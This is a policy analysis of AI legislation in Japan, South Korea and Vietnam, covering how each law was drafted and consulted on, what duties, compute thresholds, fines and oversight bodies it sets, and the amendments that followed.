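The group met seven times between 2 August 2024 and 4 February 2025, and heard all its witnesses in three meetings over three weeks. On 23 August it heard the legal scholar Shishido, the lawyer Takayuki Matsuo, the education company Benesse, the city of Kobe and the research network AI Japan. On 10 September it heard the AI companies ABEJA and Preferred Networks, the delivery firm Yamato and a committee on international AI standards. On 12 September it heard Google, Microsoft, Meta, NTT, the bank SMBC and Sudo, a professor at Chuo University. The 15 witnesses did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any organisation of authors or artists.

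The members didn't meet again until 26 December, when they had a complete draft. The secretariat had presumably written most of it in the meantime. The members discussed it twice that day, and the second meeting, which Prime Minister Ishiba attended, lasted half an hour.

### The public comments

The government took comments on the draft from 27 December to 23 January, and the Cabinet Office also published an English version. The secretariat counted 4,557 comments, according to *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Of these, 4,217 (93%) came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The individuals include anyone the secretariat couldn't identify as an organisation.

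| Group | Organisations that commented |
|---|---|
| American technology companies and their association | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce Japan, Workday Japan, BSA |
| Larger Japanese technology companies | Bengo4.com, Fujitsu, Hitachi, LY Corporation, NEC, NTT Data, SoftBank, Yayoi |
| Other companies | Acompany, AiCAN, Chiteki Rieki, ikura, Tavern, Ueno Motors, Yokota Giken, Yosida Science |
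| Media and rights holders | Anime and film culture association (NAFCA), film copyright company, music copyright society (JASRAC), newspaper association, recording industry association, Universal Music |
| Business and professional bodies | AI Governance Association, electronics industry association (JEITA), financial data association (FDUA), information management body JIPDEC, Japan Association of New Economy, patent attorneys' association |
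| Consumer and research bodies | Association of consumer advisers, communications research institute NICT |

Individuals who responded to the consultation mainly asked for penalties, disclosure of training data and rules against deepfakes, and some objected that no rights holders were among the members or witnesses. Organisations worried more about heavy investigations, unclear definitions and rules that differed from those abroad. People who respond to a consultation aren't a representative sample, but in a KPMG survey, 77% of Japanese respondents also thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share in 17 countries.

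In response to the comments, the secretariat edited some passages and added examples of what developers might be asked to do under future guidelines, such as reducing inappropriate output and disclosing risks. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), it told members on 4 February that the edits didn't alter the substance. The members approved the text that evening without objection.

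### The case for existing law

The council and study group set out their reasons in their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025). They began with harms that Japanese law already covers. People who swapped celebrities' faces into pornography, used generative AI to write a computer virus or created a fictitious woman to defraud people had committed offences under existing statutes. The report matches each type of AI risk with the laws that apply to it, including copyright and product liability law.

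No law is listed for the risk of people losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across many tasks. The draft also listed none for harmful relationships between people and AI. A member of the public suggested the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, and the secretariat added it, though such an act probably does little to control a chatbot. JEITA had proposed that any new law concentrate on these two gaps.

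The council and study group also compared penalties with guidelines. Penalties let officials compel companies to comply, but they require precise rules, which take time to write and become outdated. Ministries can revise guidelines quickly, but guidelines depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The members feared that Japanese companies would be so careful to comply with a new regulation that they would hold back lawful research and products. Japan was already behind in adopting generative AI, which 9.1% of individuals used, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China.

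They were sceptical of using training compute, the most obvious test, to choose which developers to regulate, because some highly capable models no longer depended on scale. The AI Governance Association shared this doubt, but commenters disagreed about the alternative. JEITA wanted Japan to stay in line with other countries' measures, and Meta wanted the government to justify any criterion that other countries didn't use.

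The resulting rule was to legislate only where voluntary effort couldn't be expected to work. The council and study group wanted legislation for a central coordinating body and for the government's requests for information, because both needed a legal basis.

The December 2024 draft already planned to rely on guidelines, information-gathering and advice. President Trump returned to office the next month and, on 20 January 2025, revoked the American order that required developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to submit reports. His return therefore can't fully explain Japan's choice, although officials may have expected the change after he won the election in November.

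It is harder to say who dropped the penalties in the LDP outline, because the minutes don't name the members who spoke. They record no objection from any of the three authors.

### What the Act requires

The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) is a basic act of 28 articles. The table compares it with the LDP outline.

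| Subject | Outline, February 2024 | Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers that the government designates | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Main duty | Seven safety measures | Cooperation with government measures |
| Regular reports | Yes | No |
| Investigation | Demands for information and inspections | Research, analysis of cases, guidance and advice |
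| Detailed standards | Written by industry | Government guidelines that follow international norms |
| Penalties | Fines and criminal penalties | None |

Under Article 7, companies "must cooperate" with measures taken by national and local government, whereas under Article 8 citizens need only endeavour to do so. The duty covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so a bakery that takes orders through a chatbot has the same duty as the company that trained the model. Article 7 also says that businesses should make active use of AI, which shows how much of the Act is about promotion.

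Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI at home and abroad, analyses cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. Based on its findings, it gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". The article gives officials no express power to enter a building, seize documents, withdraw a model or fine anyone. A company that ignores a government request may be in breach of Article 7, but the Act specifies no consequence for that breach.

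The council and study group had wanted rules that clearly covered foreign companies. The Act has no separate clause on foreign companies and doesn't require them to have a local representative. Article 7 applies to "any person" who intends to develop or provide AI products. This wording is wide enough to include an American developer but gives Japan no extra power over one.

The review clause requires the government to examine how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The clause sets no date, so the government could start on changes at once or leave the Act alone for years.

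### The headquarters, the plan and the guidelines

The Act created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which is headed by the Prime Minister and includes all ministers. The Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are its deputy heads, and the Cabinet Office does its staff work. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies, and can ask anyone else for help when it particularly needs it.

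Advisers had hoped the headquarters would push reluctant ministries. At the December meeting, one member said some ministries were showing little interest in AI. The member wanted the centre to lead checks on whether employers were using it lawfully in recruitment. In February another asked for specialist staff, a proper budget, published reasoning and independent audits of sensitive decisions, but the Act does not provide for such audits.

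An expert panel advises the headquarters. The Act doesn't mention the panel, so it doesn't require ministries to respond to the panel's recommendations. In South Korea, by contrast, agencies must respond when the national committee proposes a change in the law.

The headquarters also drafts the AI Basic Plan, which sets the government's AI policy and lists the measures it will take. The Prime Minister submits the draft to the Cabinet and publishes the result. The Cabinet can change the plan by the same procedure, without a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. It adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. The plan aims to widen the use of AI, strengthen its development in Japan, make it trustworthy and help society adapt to it.

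The most detailed guidance for companies is in the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries published in April 2024, before the Act. The guidelines give developers, providers and business users ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and advise them to match their precautions to the risk. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) said about 100 people from companies, universities and civic and consumer groups were consulted on the text. The two ministries treat the guidelines as open to revision and had issued an update by November 2024. Article 13 of the Act now requires the government to issue guidelines, but it doesn't make them binding on companies.

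### Why companies were expected to comply

The council and study group believed that a statutory duty would influence companies even without a penalty. Officials would investigate serious incidents, advise the companies involved and publish their findings. Customers could then choose safer suppliers. Developers who wanted public contracts would also have to meet government purchasing guidelines, which would give them another reason to take care.

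Some businesses preferred a law without penalties. The Japan Association of New Economy argued that penalties could discourage research and that duties could be effective without them. Matsuo said the plan went beyond a choice between hard and soft law, because the government would gain some power to investigate while keeping room to respond quickly. Another member called it the best policy available at the time.

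Another member gave evidence against relying on goodwill. According to the December minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), this member said that few Japanese companies seemed to know the OECD's AI principles, which Japan had helped to create, and that some didn't appear to follow them. The principles say people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them, and the member doubted that Japanese employers allowed this in recruitment. A speaker concerned with consumers wanted strict legal rules against AI fraud, since swindlers have no reputation to protect.

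SoftBank objected on competition grounds, warning that some foreign companies would weigh the risk of penalties against the profits and move into legal grey areas while their Japanese rivals held back. JEITA pointed out that the argument relied on Japanese companies' respect for the law and so might not apply to foreign companies, although it added that many foreign companies had higher ethical standards than companies in Japan.

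The interim report acknowledges that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, which supports JEITA's point. A Japanese company that deals with its ministry every week has good reason to accept the ministry's advice. An American or Chinese frontier developer has less to lose by ignoring it, and holds the information that the LDP outline would have let the government demand.

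## South Korea: the AI Basic Act and its compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of high-performance AI to assess its risks and report the results to the government. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which passed five months later, has no such requirement. But the Korean requirement covers only models that meet three conditions. When the act took effect in January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) believed that no model in the world met all three.

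### From 19 bills to one act

The National Assembly received its first AI bill in 2020. The bill stalled, partly because critics thought it put industry ahead of citizens, according to *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* (Mulrenan, 2026). A merged bill from 2023 didn't become law either.

After the 2024 election, members started again, and the Assembly combined 19 bills into one. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The Assembly passed the combined text on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The law professor Choi describes the support as overwhelming and bipartisan in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

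The Act's content probably made it easier for legislators to agree on it during a political crisis. By Mulrenan's count, only six of the original 43 articles put duties on businesses. Most of the others concern government support for research, training data, start-ups and data centres, which few legislators had reason to oppose.

The disagreement was about those six articles. MSIT wanted minimal regulation and a legal basis for supporting the industry. Companies wanted precise definitions and more time. Rights groups wanted protection for people harmed by AI, and penalties large enough to matter to large companies. The act left the hardest questions open, with no figure for training compute and no detailed criteria for high-impact AI. MSIT had to set these in the decree and its guidelines, so much of the argument took place after the vote.

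### Three sets of duties

| Duties | Who has them | Main requirements | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | Companies offering services that use generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance; label generated output | Fine for failing to tell users; for missing labels, an order first |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Developers and companies that build services on their models | Check whether the system qualifies; manage risks, explain results, protect users, supervise, keep records | Order first |
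| High-performance AI (Article 32) | Developers of models that meet the test | Assess and reduce risks; prepare for incidents; report to MSIT | Order first |

The transparency duties affect the most companies. A service can tell users about its AI on the screen, in a manual or in its terms of service. For ordinary output, an invisible watermark is enough, although Eichen says users must still see a readable notice once. Deepfakes always need a label that people can recognise, and under MSIT's guidelines a generated video should show a logo throughout. Companies don't need to label anything if the use of AI is obvious or purely internal. The act regulates businesses, not their users, so it doesn't require a private person who makes and posts a deepfake to label it.

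A company has to decide before launch whether its system counts as high-impact AI. It first checks whether the system is used in one of the listed areas, and then whether it could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The guidelines give a lot of weight to human review. A bank's loan system, for example, usually falls outside the category if loan officers properly examine each AI recommendation and make the final decision, but is more likely to fall inside if they approve whatever it suggests. A company that is unsure can ask MSIT, which normally answers within 30 days and can take 30 more, but the answer doesn't bind a court.

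In January 2026 the government said that no service in South Korea was high-impact under this test, though self-driving vehicles that need no human driver could become so (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

A company with a high-impact system must keep its compliance records for five years. It must also publish the main points of its plans and the contact details of the person supervising the system. It only has to make an effort to assess the system's effects on basic rights, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way. MSIT accepts compliance with similar duties in other laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, so that makers of medical software don't have to repeat the work.

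### The test for high-performance AI

MSIT's first draft set the compute threshold and left the other criteria to a ministerial notice. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives the final test, under Article 24 of the decree. A model is covered if it:

- used a cumulative total of at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training;
- applies cutting-edge AI technology; and
- is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on basic rights.

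Eichen gives the same three conditions, adds impacts on life and safety to the third, and says a model must meet all three. He mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* interprets the September 2025 drafts differently, as covering models above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". That would have let MSIT regulate a dangerous model that used less compute. But MSIT's November 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the risk criteria as requirements in addition to the threshold, so a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is outside Article 32 however capable it is.

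MSIT took the threshold from abroad. Its release cites an American standard of 10²⁶ FLOP and California's law on frontier AI, which uses the same figure. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* traces the threshold to a US national security memorandum. The day before South Korea promulgated its act, President Trump revoked the American reporting order that used 10²⁶, so California's law was the better precedent by the time MSIT published its draft.

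The condition about cutting-edge technology partly solves the problem of fixed thresholds. As more models pass 10²⁶ FLOP, older ones can drop out of the category without any change to the decree. But the condition also makes the test harder to apply. The draft guidelines give developers three ways to estimate their own compute (a theoretical calculation, a statistical estimate and hardware logs), but whether a model is still cutting-edge depends on what other companies have released.

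In September 2025 MSIT said that no model had reached the compute threshold, despite Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, but that it expected some to do so soon. In January 2026 it said that no model, Korean or foreign, met all the criteria. That could be true even if several models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. But MSIT could hardly have thought that the world's leading models weren't cutting-edge, so it must have doubted either their compute or the scale of their effects.

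### What Article 32 asks of a developer

The developer of a qualifying model needs a programme for finding, assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life. In Eichen's account of how this works in practice, staff look for security weaknesses, bias and possible misuse, partly through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams assesses the risks, and the developer updates the assessments every quarter. After each fix, the group reassesses the risk to see whether the fix worked.

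The developer also needs a team to handle safety incidents, which include harmful output, leaks of personal data and loss of control over the system. It has to tell MSIT within 24 hours of learning of an incident, send a first response report within seven days and report on the resolution within 15 days. The September draft, as Baker Botts summarised it, gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, so MSIT seems to have shortened the deadline.

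Another company can become subject to these duties if it changes the model substantially, for example by altering the architecture, fine-tuning the model in a way that changes its risks, or building it into a high-impact system.

The developer first judges for itself whether its model qualifies, and sends MSIT its safety documents within three months of determining that it does. If an American laboratory concludes that its model does not meet one of the three conditions, it sends nothing, and MSIT would need an outside estimate or an investigation to show that the model qualifies. In 2024, the Japanese lawyers had worried about a similar dependence on foreign developers.

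### Fines of up to 30 million won

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300, and the act contains no criminal penalties for companies that breach these duties. Article 43 allows a fine in three situations: a company fails to tell users in advance about its AI, a foreign company fails to appoint a required representative, or a company ignores an order from MSIT.

Skipping the Article 32 risk assessment is not one of these three breaches, so MSIT could fine a developer for it only after investigating, ordering the developer to stop or correct the violation, and finding that it had disobeyed. The order could matter much more than the fine to a large company, since changing or withdrawing a product is expensive, but the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won.

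Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative if they pass any of three thresholds: total annual revenue of 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in South Korea. For a company that only just reaches the first threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue.

### The consultation on the decree

MSIT had promised a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but missed the date, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee's 2026 paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Chambers reports that when the draft came out in September, MSIT said it had already held more than 70 rounds of consultation with industry, academics, civil society and other ministries. MSIT also published two draft notices and five sets of guidelines that month. The formal comment period on the decree ran from 12 November to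 22 December.

The American technology association CCIA (2025) wanted the decree to separate the duties of companies that develop AI from those of companies that build it into their services. It argued that the act applied the term "AI business" too broadly and inconsistently. BSA (2025), the software association that had also commented in Japan, wrote to MSIT in October, then again on the last day of the comment period because it considered its earlier concerns unresolved.

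ITIF criticized Article 32 most directly. It wanted the Assembly to remove compute from the article, arguing that compute doesn't reliably predict risk, and to have the country's AI safety institute test models after release. But that would be too late if a model caused an incident inside its developer's own systems before release, and the institute would still need a way to choose which models to test.

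Other critics wanted a delay, and at least one lawmaker proposed postponing the act until January 2029. On 24 December MSIT refused to suspend any obligations and said it would keep the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The comment period had closed only two days earlier, so although MSIT had heard many of the objections in the autumn, it can't have spent long on the last submissions.

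The final decree is more lenient on foreign companies than the November draft in at least one respect. Under the draft, a foreign company also needed a representative if officials asked it for data after an incident. Under the final decree, a company below the three thresholds needs one only after MSIT has fined it for disobeying an order. MSIT could therefore have nobody in the country to contact after an incident at a small foreign developer.

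MSIT also widened the grace period. In September it planned not to impose fines for at least a year, but to keep investigating and issuing corrective orders. By January the grace period covered investigations too, except in very serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim say it does, whereas Eichen says MSIT can still issue them. The grace period lasts until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

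MSIT thus refused to suspend the duties but paused almost all enforcement of them. For companies that had asked for a delay, the practical effect in the first year is much the same as getting one.

### Start-ups, rights groups and the replies

In a December 2025 survey by the network Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply with the act. The decree and guidelines weren't final at the time, so nobody could have known exactly what to prepare. Start-ups also complained that the act treats companies of all sizes alike, although a small firm has no legal department to write risk plans and keep records.

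MSIT offered companies help rather than exemptions. It opened a support desk, promised consulting, and planned to pay part of the cost of certification and impact assessments. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the ministry knew smaller companies had worries and would work through them as they arose. If the government is right that no domestic service is high-impact and no model is high-performance, few start-ups face the heaviest duties, and most would have to comply only with the rules on notices and labels.

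Korean companies also complained that the law favours foreign rivals. The act covers any foreign company whose AI may affect users in South Korea, and its thresholds only determine which of them need a local representative. Mulrenan, however, reports the objection that foreign firms only have to comply if they pass certain thresholds. The complaint makes more sense as a prediction about enforcement, since MSIT will find it easier to investigate an office in Seoul than one in California.

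Rights groups object that the act does little for people harmed by AI. Helen Lee gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 turned ordinary photos of people into sexual images. The AI Basic Act would require only a label on such an image, which would not help the person shown. Under other Korean laws, making sexual deepfakes to distribute them can lead to five years in prison, but those laws apply to the person who makes the image. A fine of 30 million won would do little to deter the company that supplied the tool.

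The lawyer Markus Beham told Mulrenan that any AI law should give people redress when a system violates their rights. In its guidelines, MSIT tells providers of high-impact services to set up procedures for redress and compensation. But the guidelines aren't binding, and according to the government, they applied to no domestic service in January.

South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's unclear wording would create gaps and loopholes. The privacy lawyer Min criticised the draft as too weak in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. MSIT generally replied that the act is a start. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," Kim said. Officials can still investigate the worst cases during the grace period because it has an exception for human rights violations. Helen Lee wants higher penalties and a timetable for phasing in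 enforcement instead of another extension.

### Changes to the act in 2026

The Assembly amended the act before it took effect. It passed the amendment on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026. The parts that reorganised the National AI Strategy Committee and supported skilled workers applied from 22 January, and the rest had to wait until 21 July for a revised decree. The May draft of that decree, which Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) summarises, would do the following:

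- **Public purchasing:** an industry association confirms which products use AI, and public bodies give those products priority when they buy.
- **Access:** the state can help pay for AI services for disabled people, people over 65, jobseekers and other groups, including employees of small firms outside the capital region.
- **Investment:** ministries can ask for money from a state venture fund to go to AI start-ups.
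- **Research:** universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the science minister's permission.

The July changes therefore aimed to promote AI and did not alter the test for high-performance AI. On the day they took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that industry was still unhappy with the criteria for high-impact AI.

Members of the Assembly had meanwhile proposed more changes. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, who describes eight of them:

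| Introduced | Lead sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Companies set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems |
| 26 June | Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | Developers may train AI on data that isn't personal |
| 8 July | Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | No label for minor edits such as colour correction |
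| 21 July | Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Public bodies carry out a security review before using AI |
| 26 July | Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable labels; service providers add visible ones |
| 3 August | Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | The state designates and manages high-risk models |
| June to August | Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | AI that assigns work or manages staff counts as high-impact |
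| June to August | Not named | Children and teenagers join the groups entitled to support |

Four of these sponsors (Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young, Ahn and Kim Sung-won) had written bills that went into the original act. This suggests they were dissatisfied with the 2024 compromise.

Kim Sung-won's bill matters most for frontier AI. It would let the state designate models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and it is meant to protect essential infrastructure from AI-driven cyberattacks. The state could designate a model that is very good at hacking even if it was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The sponsors argue that current law has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate safety system for high-risk models. Their argument leaves out Article 32, but if no model meets that article's test, the gap they describe exists in practice.

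On 7 August two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were with the Assembly's science committee. The designation bill's progress since then is unclear. A separate amendment on data, also sponsored by Kim Hyun, has passed. The science committee approved it on 22 September, according to SBS's *김현 대표 발의한 'AI·데이터 혁신 3법' 과방위 통과*, and the Cabinet approved it on 13 October. It requires training data produced in government projects to go to a public platform, AI Hub, from April 2027, with exceptions for trade secrets, privacy, copyright and national security. AI Hub held 945 datasets at the end of 2025, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

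The changes that have become law so far provide money, data or customers for the AI industry.

### The National AI Strategy Committee

The President chairs the committee, which began in September 2024 as the National AI Committee. The act gave it a legal basis. It relaunched under its present name in September 2025 and started work on a national plan, the *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

The committee's eight subcommittees and six task forces held about 100 meetings in three months. Members also met for a two-day debate and consulted a council of the vice-ministers responsible for AI in each ministry. The final plan, from February 2026, has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations meant to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its 12 areas include computing infrastructure, talent, defence and culture. None has safety in its title, although safety work could fit under several.

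The committee reviews and coordinates policy across ministries, but it can't spend money on carrying out its policies. It also can't force ministries to follow its decisions, Korea JoongAng Daily points out, and more than half of its 13 legal functions concern promoting industry. Agencies have to respond when the committee recommends a change in the law, but in practice its authority probably depends on how much the President supports it.

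On 6 November 2026 the committee tried to bring some order to AI legislation. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by 19 October, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's whole four-year term. The committee sorted 274 of them into four groups, according to OhmyNews:

| Subject | Bills |
|---|---|
| Preventing misuse of AI | 102 |
| Spreading AI through the economy | 90 |
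| Developing AI | 67 |
| Safety and trust | 15 |

Legislators are clearly worried about deliberate misuse. They have shown much less interest in whether the systems themselves are safe, although bills aimed at misuse may also improve safety.

The committee approved a framework under which ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one. Defence and national security are exceptions, because the act doesn't apply to AI used only for those purposes. Under the framework, ministries should also make rules predictable for companies, but act at once where they have confirmed a danger to life, safety or basic rights and the law has a clear gap. The framework is a standard for ministries, so individual members of the National Assembly can still introduce new bills.

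At the same meeting, the committee set up seven task forces with deadlines. By June 2027, one will propose ten additions to the action plan to prepare for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Another will prepare at least three scenarios for failure and recovery at AI data centres by March. Others have industrial goals, such as securing a trillion tokens of training data (세계일보, *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*).

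### The minister's case against slowing down

In September 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, rejected calls to slow AI development. He said in Seoul Shinmun's *안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) that South Korea was in no position to slow down and should instead take responsibility for its speed. His ministry believes that clear duties in the riskiest areas will let research and industry move faster everywhere else.

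MSIT is collecting cases of harm and revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. It hopes to finish in January 2027, when the grace period could end, and to publish the guidelines by mid-2027 at the latest. If it extends the grace period until the guidelines are ready, enforcement could start well over a year after the act took effect.

Bae's argument is reasonable for a country trying to catch up, because the American and Chinese companies at the frontier would carry on if South Korea slowed down alone. But the guidelines he relies on cover uses such as hiring and medical care, while calls for a slowdown are mostly about what the most capable models might do. Article 32 is the Korean rule for those models, and the guideline revision doesn't change it.

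The finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, put more emphasis on risk at the November meeting. He asked the government to focus its policy on AI safety, the effects of AI on financial markets and growing inequality.

Korea JoongAng Daily found in September that only two of the government's 533 AI projects for 2026 directly mentioned AI's harmful effects and had money to address them. Both belonged to the media regulator. One runs a platform where people can report problems such as false output, rights violations and criminal misuse, and the other studies the social risks of new technology. Together they cost about 1.4 billion won, or 0.014% of a total AI budget of 9.9 trillion won, which had tripled in a year.

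An MSIT official replied that the ministry's 2027 budget proposal includes a project to test and expand measures against AI's harmful effects, and that the number would be higher if it included projects on safety and reliability. The second point is fair, because the newspaper's method misses projects that make AI more reliable but aren't described as responses to harm. But the official gave no figure for those projects. The education ministry's budget proposal had no new project on harms, and the ministry said it was preparing guidelines on generative AI for schools.

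## Vietnam: an AI law drafted in months

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15) on 10 December 2025, about three and a half months after the government told a ministry to write it. South Korea's legislators had taken more than four years to pass their AI law. Drafts of the Vietnamese law from early October included duties for developers of general-purpose models and a compute threshold, both modelled on the EU's AI Act, but the final law has neither.

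### From a party resolution to a statute

In Vietnam, the Communist Party sets the aim of a policy before a ministry writes the bill. For AI, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, set the aim in Resolution 57 on breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. *Laying the legal foundations for responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), an article in the provincial newspaper Báo Đồng Tháp, called for an AI law in the spirit of that resolution. The government then assigned the bill to the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Assembly debated and passed it.

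Lobbyists also cite Resolution 57. In May 2026 five American business groups told the Prime Minister that strict AI rules could undermine it. This argument lets them criticise a ministry's work while agreeing with the Party.

The main steps were:

- **June 2025:** The Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which had a chapter on AI.
- **Late August:** The government asked the ministry for a separate AI law, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*.
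- **29 September to 20 October:** The ministry took public comments on its draft, by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*. The Assembly's session opened on the day comments closed.
- **21 November:** The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the bill to the Assembly, as VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reported.
- **10 December:** The Assembly passed the law.
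- **1 March 2026:** The law took effect.

The AI chapter of the June law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the new law repealed it two months later, so companies that had prepared for the chapter had to start again.

The ministry kept rewriting the text during the three weeks the public had to comment. Version 2.0 of the *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), which is headed with the name of the National Assembly (Quốc hội), is dated 6 October, and version 5.0 is dated 10 October. A company that commented in the first week may have been criticising clauses that no longer existed. Even so, an official of the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry praised the drafters' open-minded approach despite the short time, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam needs legal framework for safe, transparent AI development*.

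### What changed between the drafts and the law

The September draft closely followed the EU's AI Act. Baker McKenzie points to the draft's four risk levels, rules for general-purpose models and fines based on global revenue. The drafters added their own principles on national autonomy and cultural identity. The table compares the September and October drafts with the final text, which is available in English as LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025).

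| Subject | Drafts, September and October | Law, December |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Four, including a banned level | Three, plus a list of prohibited acts |
| General-purpose models | Duties for all, and more for those with systemic risk | No specific duties |
| Coordination | National AI committee chaired by the Prime Minister | No committee; the science ministry leads |
| Foreign providers of high-risk systems | Local company, agent or representative | Contact point; representative or commercial presence only for systems that need certification |
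| Internal research | Exempt | No general exemption |
| Fines | Share of global revenue for serious violations by large organisations | No amounts; the government sets them |
| Start of high-risk duties | July 2027 | March 2026 for new systems |

The banned level had included social scoring and the illegal mass collection of facial images for recognition databases. Neither is on the final list of prohibited acts, although the law forbids using data in ways that break privacy or cybersecurity law. The law kept some EU ideas, such as checking high-risk systems before use and labelling AI-generated content. Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, still call the result a clear case of EU influence.

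Foreign businesses got some of what they wanted. *Vietnam* (2025), which the software association BSA filed on the last day for comments, asked the ministry to drop requirements to store data in the country (data localization). It also asked for duties to focus on high-risk systems and to differ between developers and the companies that use their products. Four days after the minister presented the bill, MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization requirements in new draft AI law* (2025) reported that foreign providers of high-risk systems would no longer have to store data in Vietnam. Like the final law, the same draft required a legal representative only for systems that need certification.

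The European chamber of commerce, EuroCham, raised its concerns at a workshop on 15 October that the Assembly's science committee ran with the ministry and the Vietnamese chamber. It thought the exemption for AI projects not yet on the market could leave a legal gap, and the exemption was later removed. It also asked for specific protection for children and for duties on users. The law lists children among the groups that AI must not exploit, and requires users of high-risk systems to follow safety instructions. But its request for a clearer definition of high-risk AI had little effect on the law, which left the detail to the government.

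The chambers may not have caused the changes. A joint statement on trade by the United States and Vietnam in October had included a commitment to address non-tariff barriers, so the Vietnamese government also had a diplomatic reason to make the law easier for American companies.

The law gave businesses less time to comply than the September draft, which would have given existing high-risk systems until at least July 2029. The Assembly passed lighter duties for foreign companies but made them take effect much sooner.

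### General-purpose models in the drafts and the law

In the draft of 6 October, a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if it met any one of three tests:

- its total training compute exceeded a threshold set by the government;
- it had a significant actual effect in Vietnam, for example because of its number of users;
- the national AI committee designated it on other grounds.

The government would have had six months after the law took effect to set the threshold. Unlike South Korea's test, which requires a model to meet every condition, Vietnam's could have covered a widely used chatbot regardless of its training compute. By 10 October the compute test was vaguer, referring to a model's scale, computing capacity or range of uses.

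Developers of these models would have had to evaluate them with standard tools, attack them in tests, keep reducing their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers. If a model met the criteria for compute or wide effects, its developer would have had to notify officials before release, but could have argued that it posed no systemic risk. Officials could have suspended a model or banned it from the Vietnamese market. Losing that market would probably hurt a large developer more than South Korea's small fines.

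The idea seems to have survived until the Assembly's session, because the Assembly's library lists "systemic risk" as a keyword for Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo lần 1, 2* (2025), the first two drafts from that session. The late-November draft reduced the duties for general-purpose models, according to MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, and added fines of up to 2% of global revenue. The remaining duties and the 2% figure were gone by 10 December.

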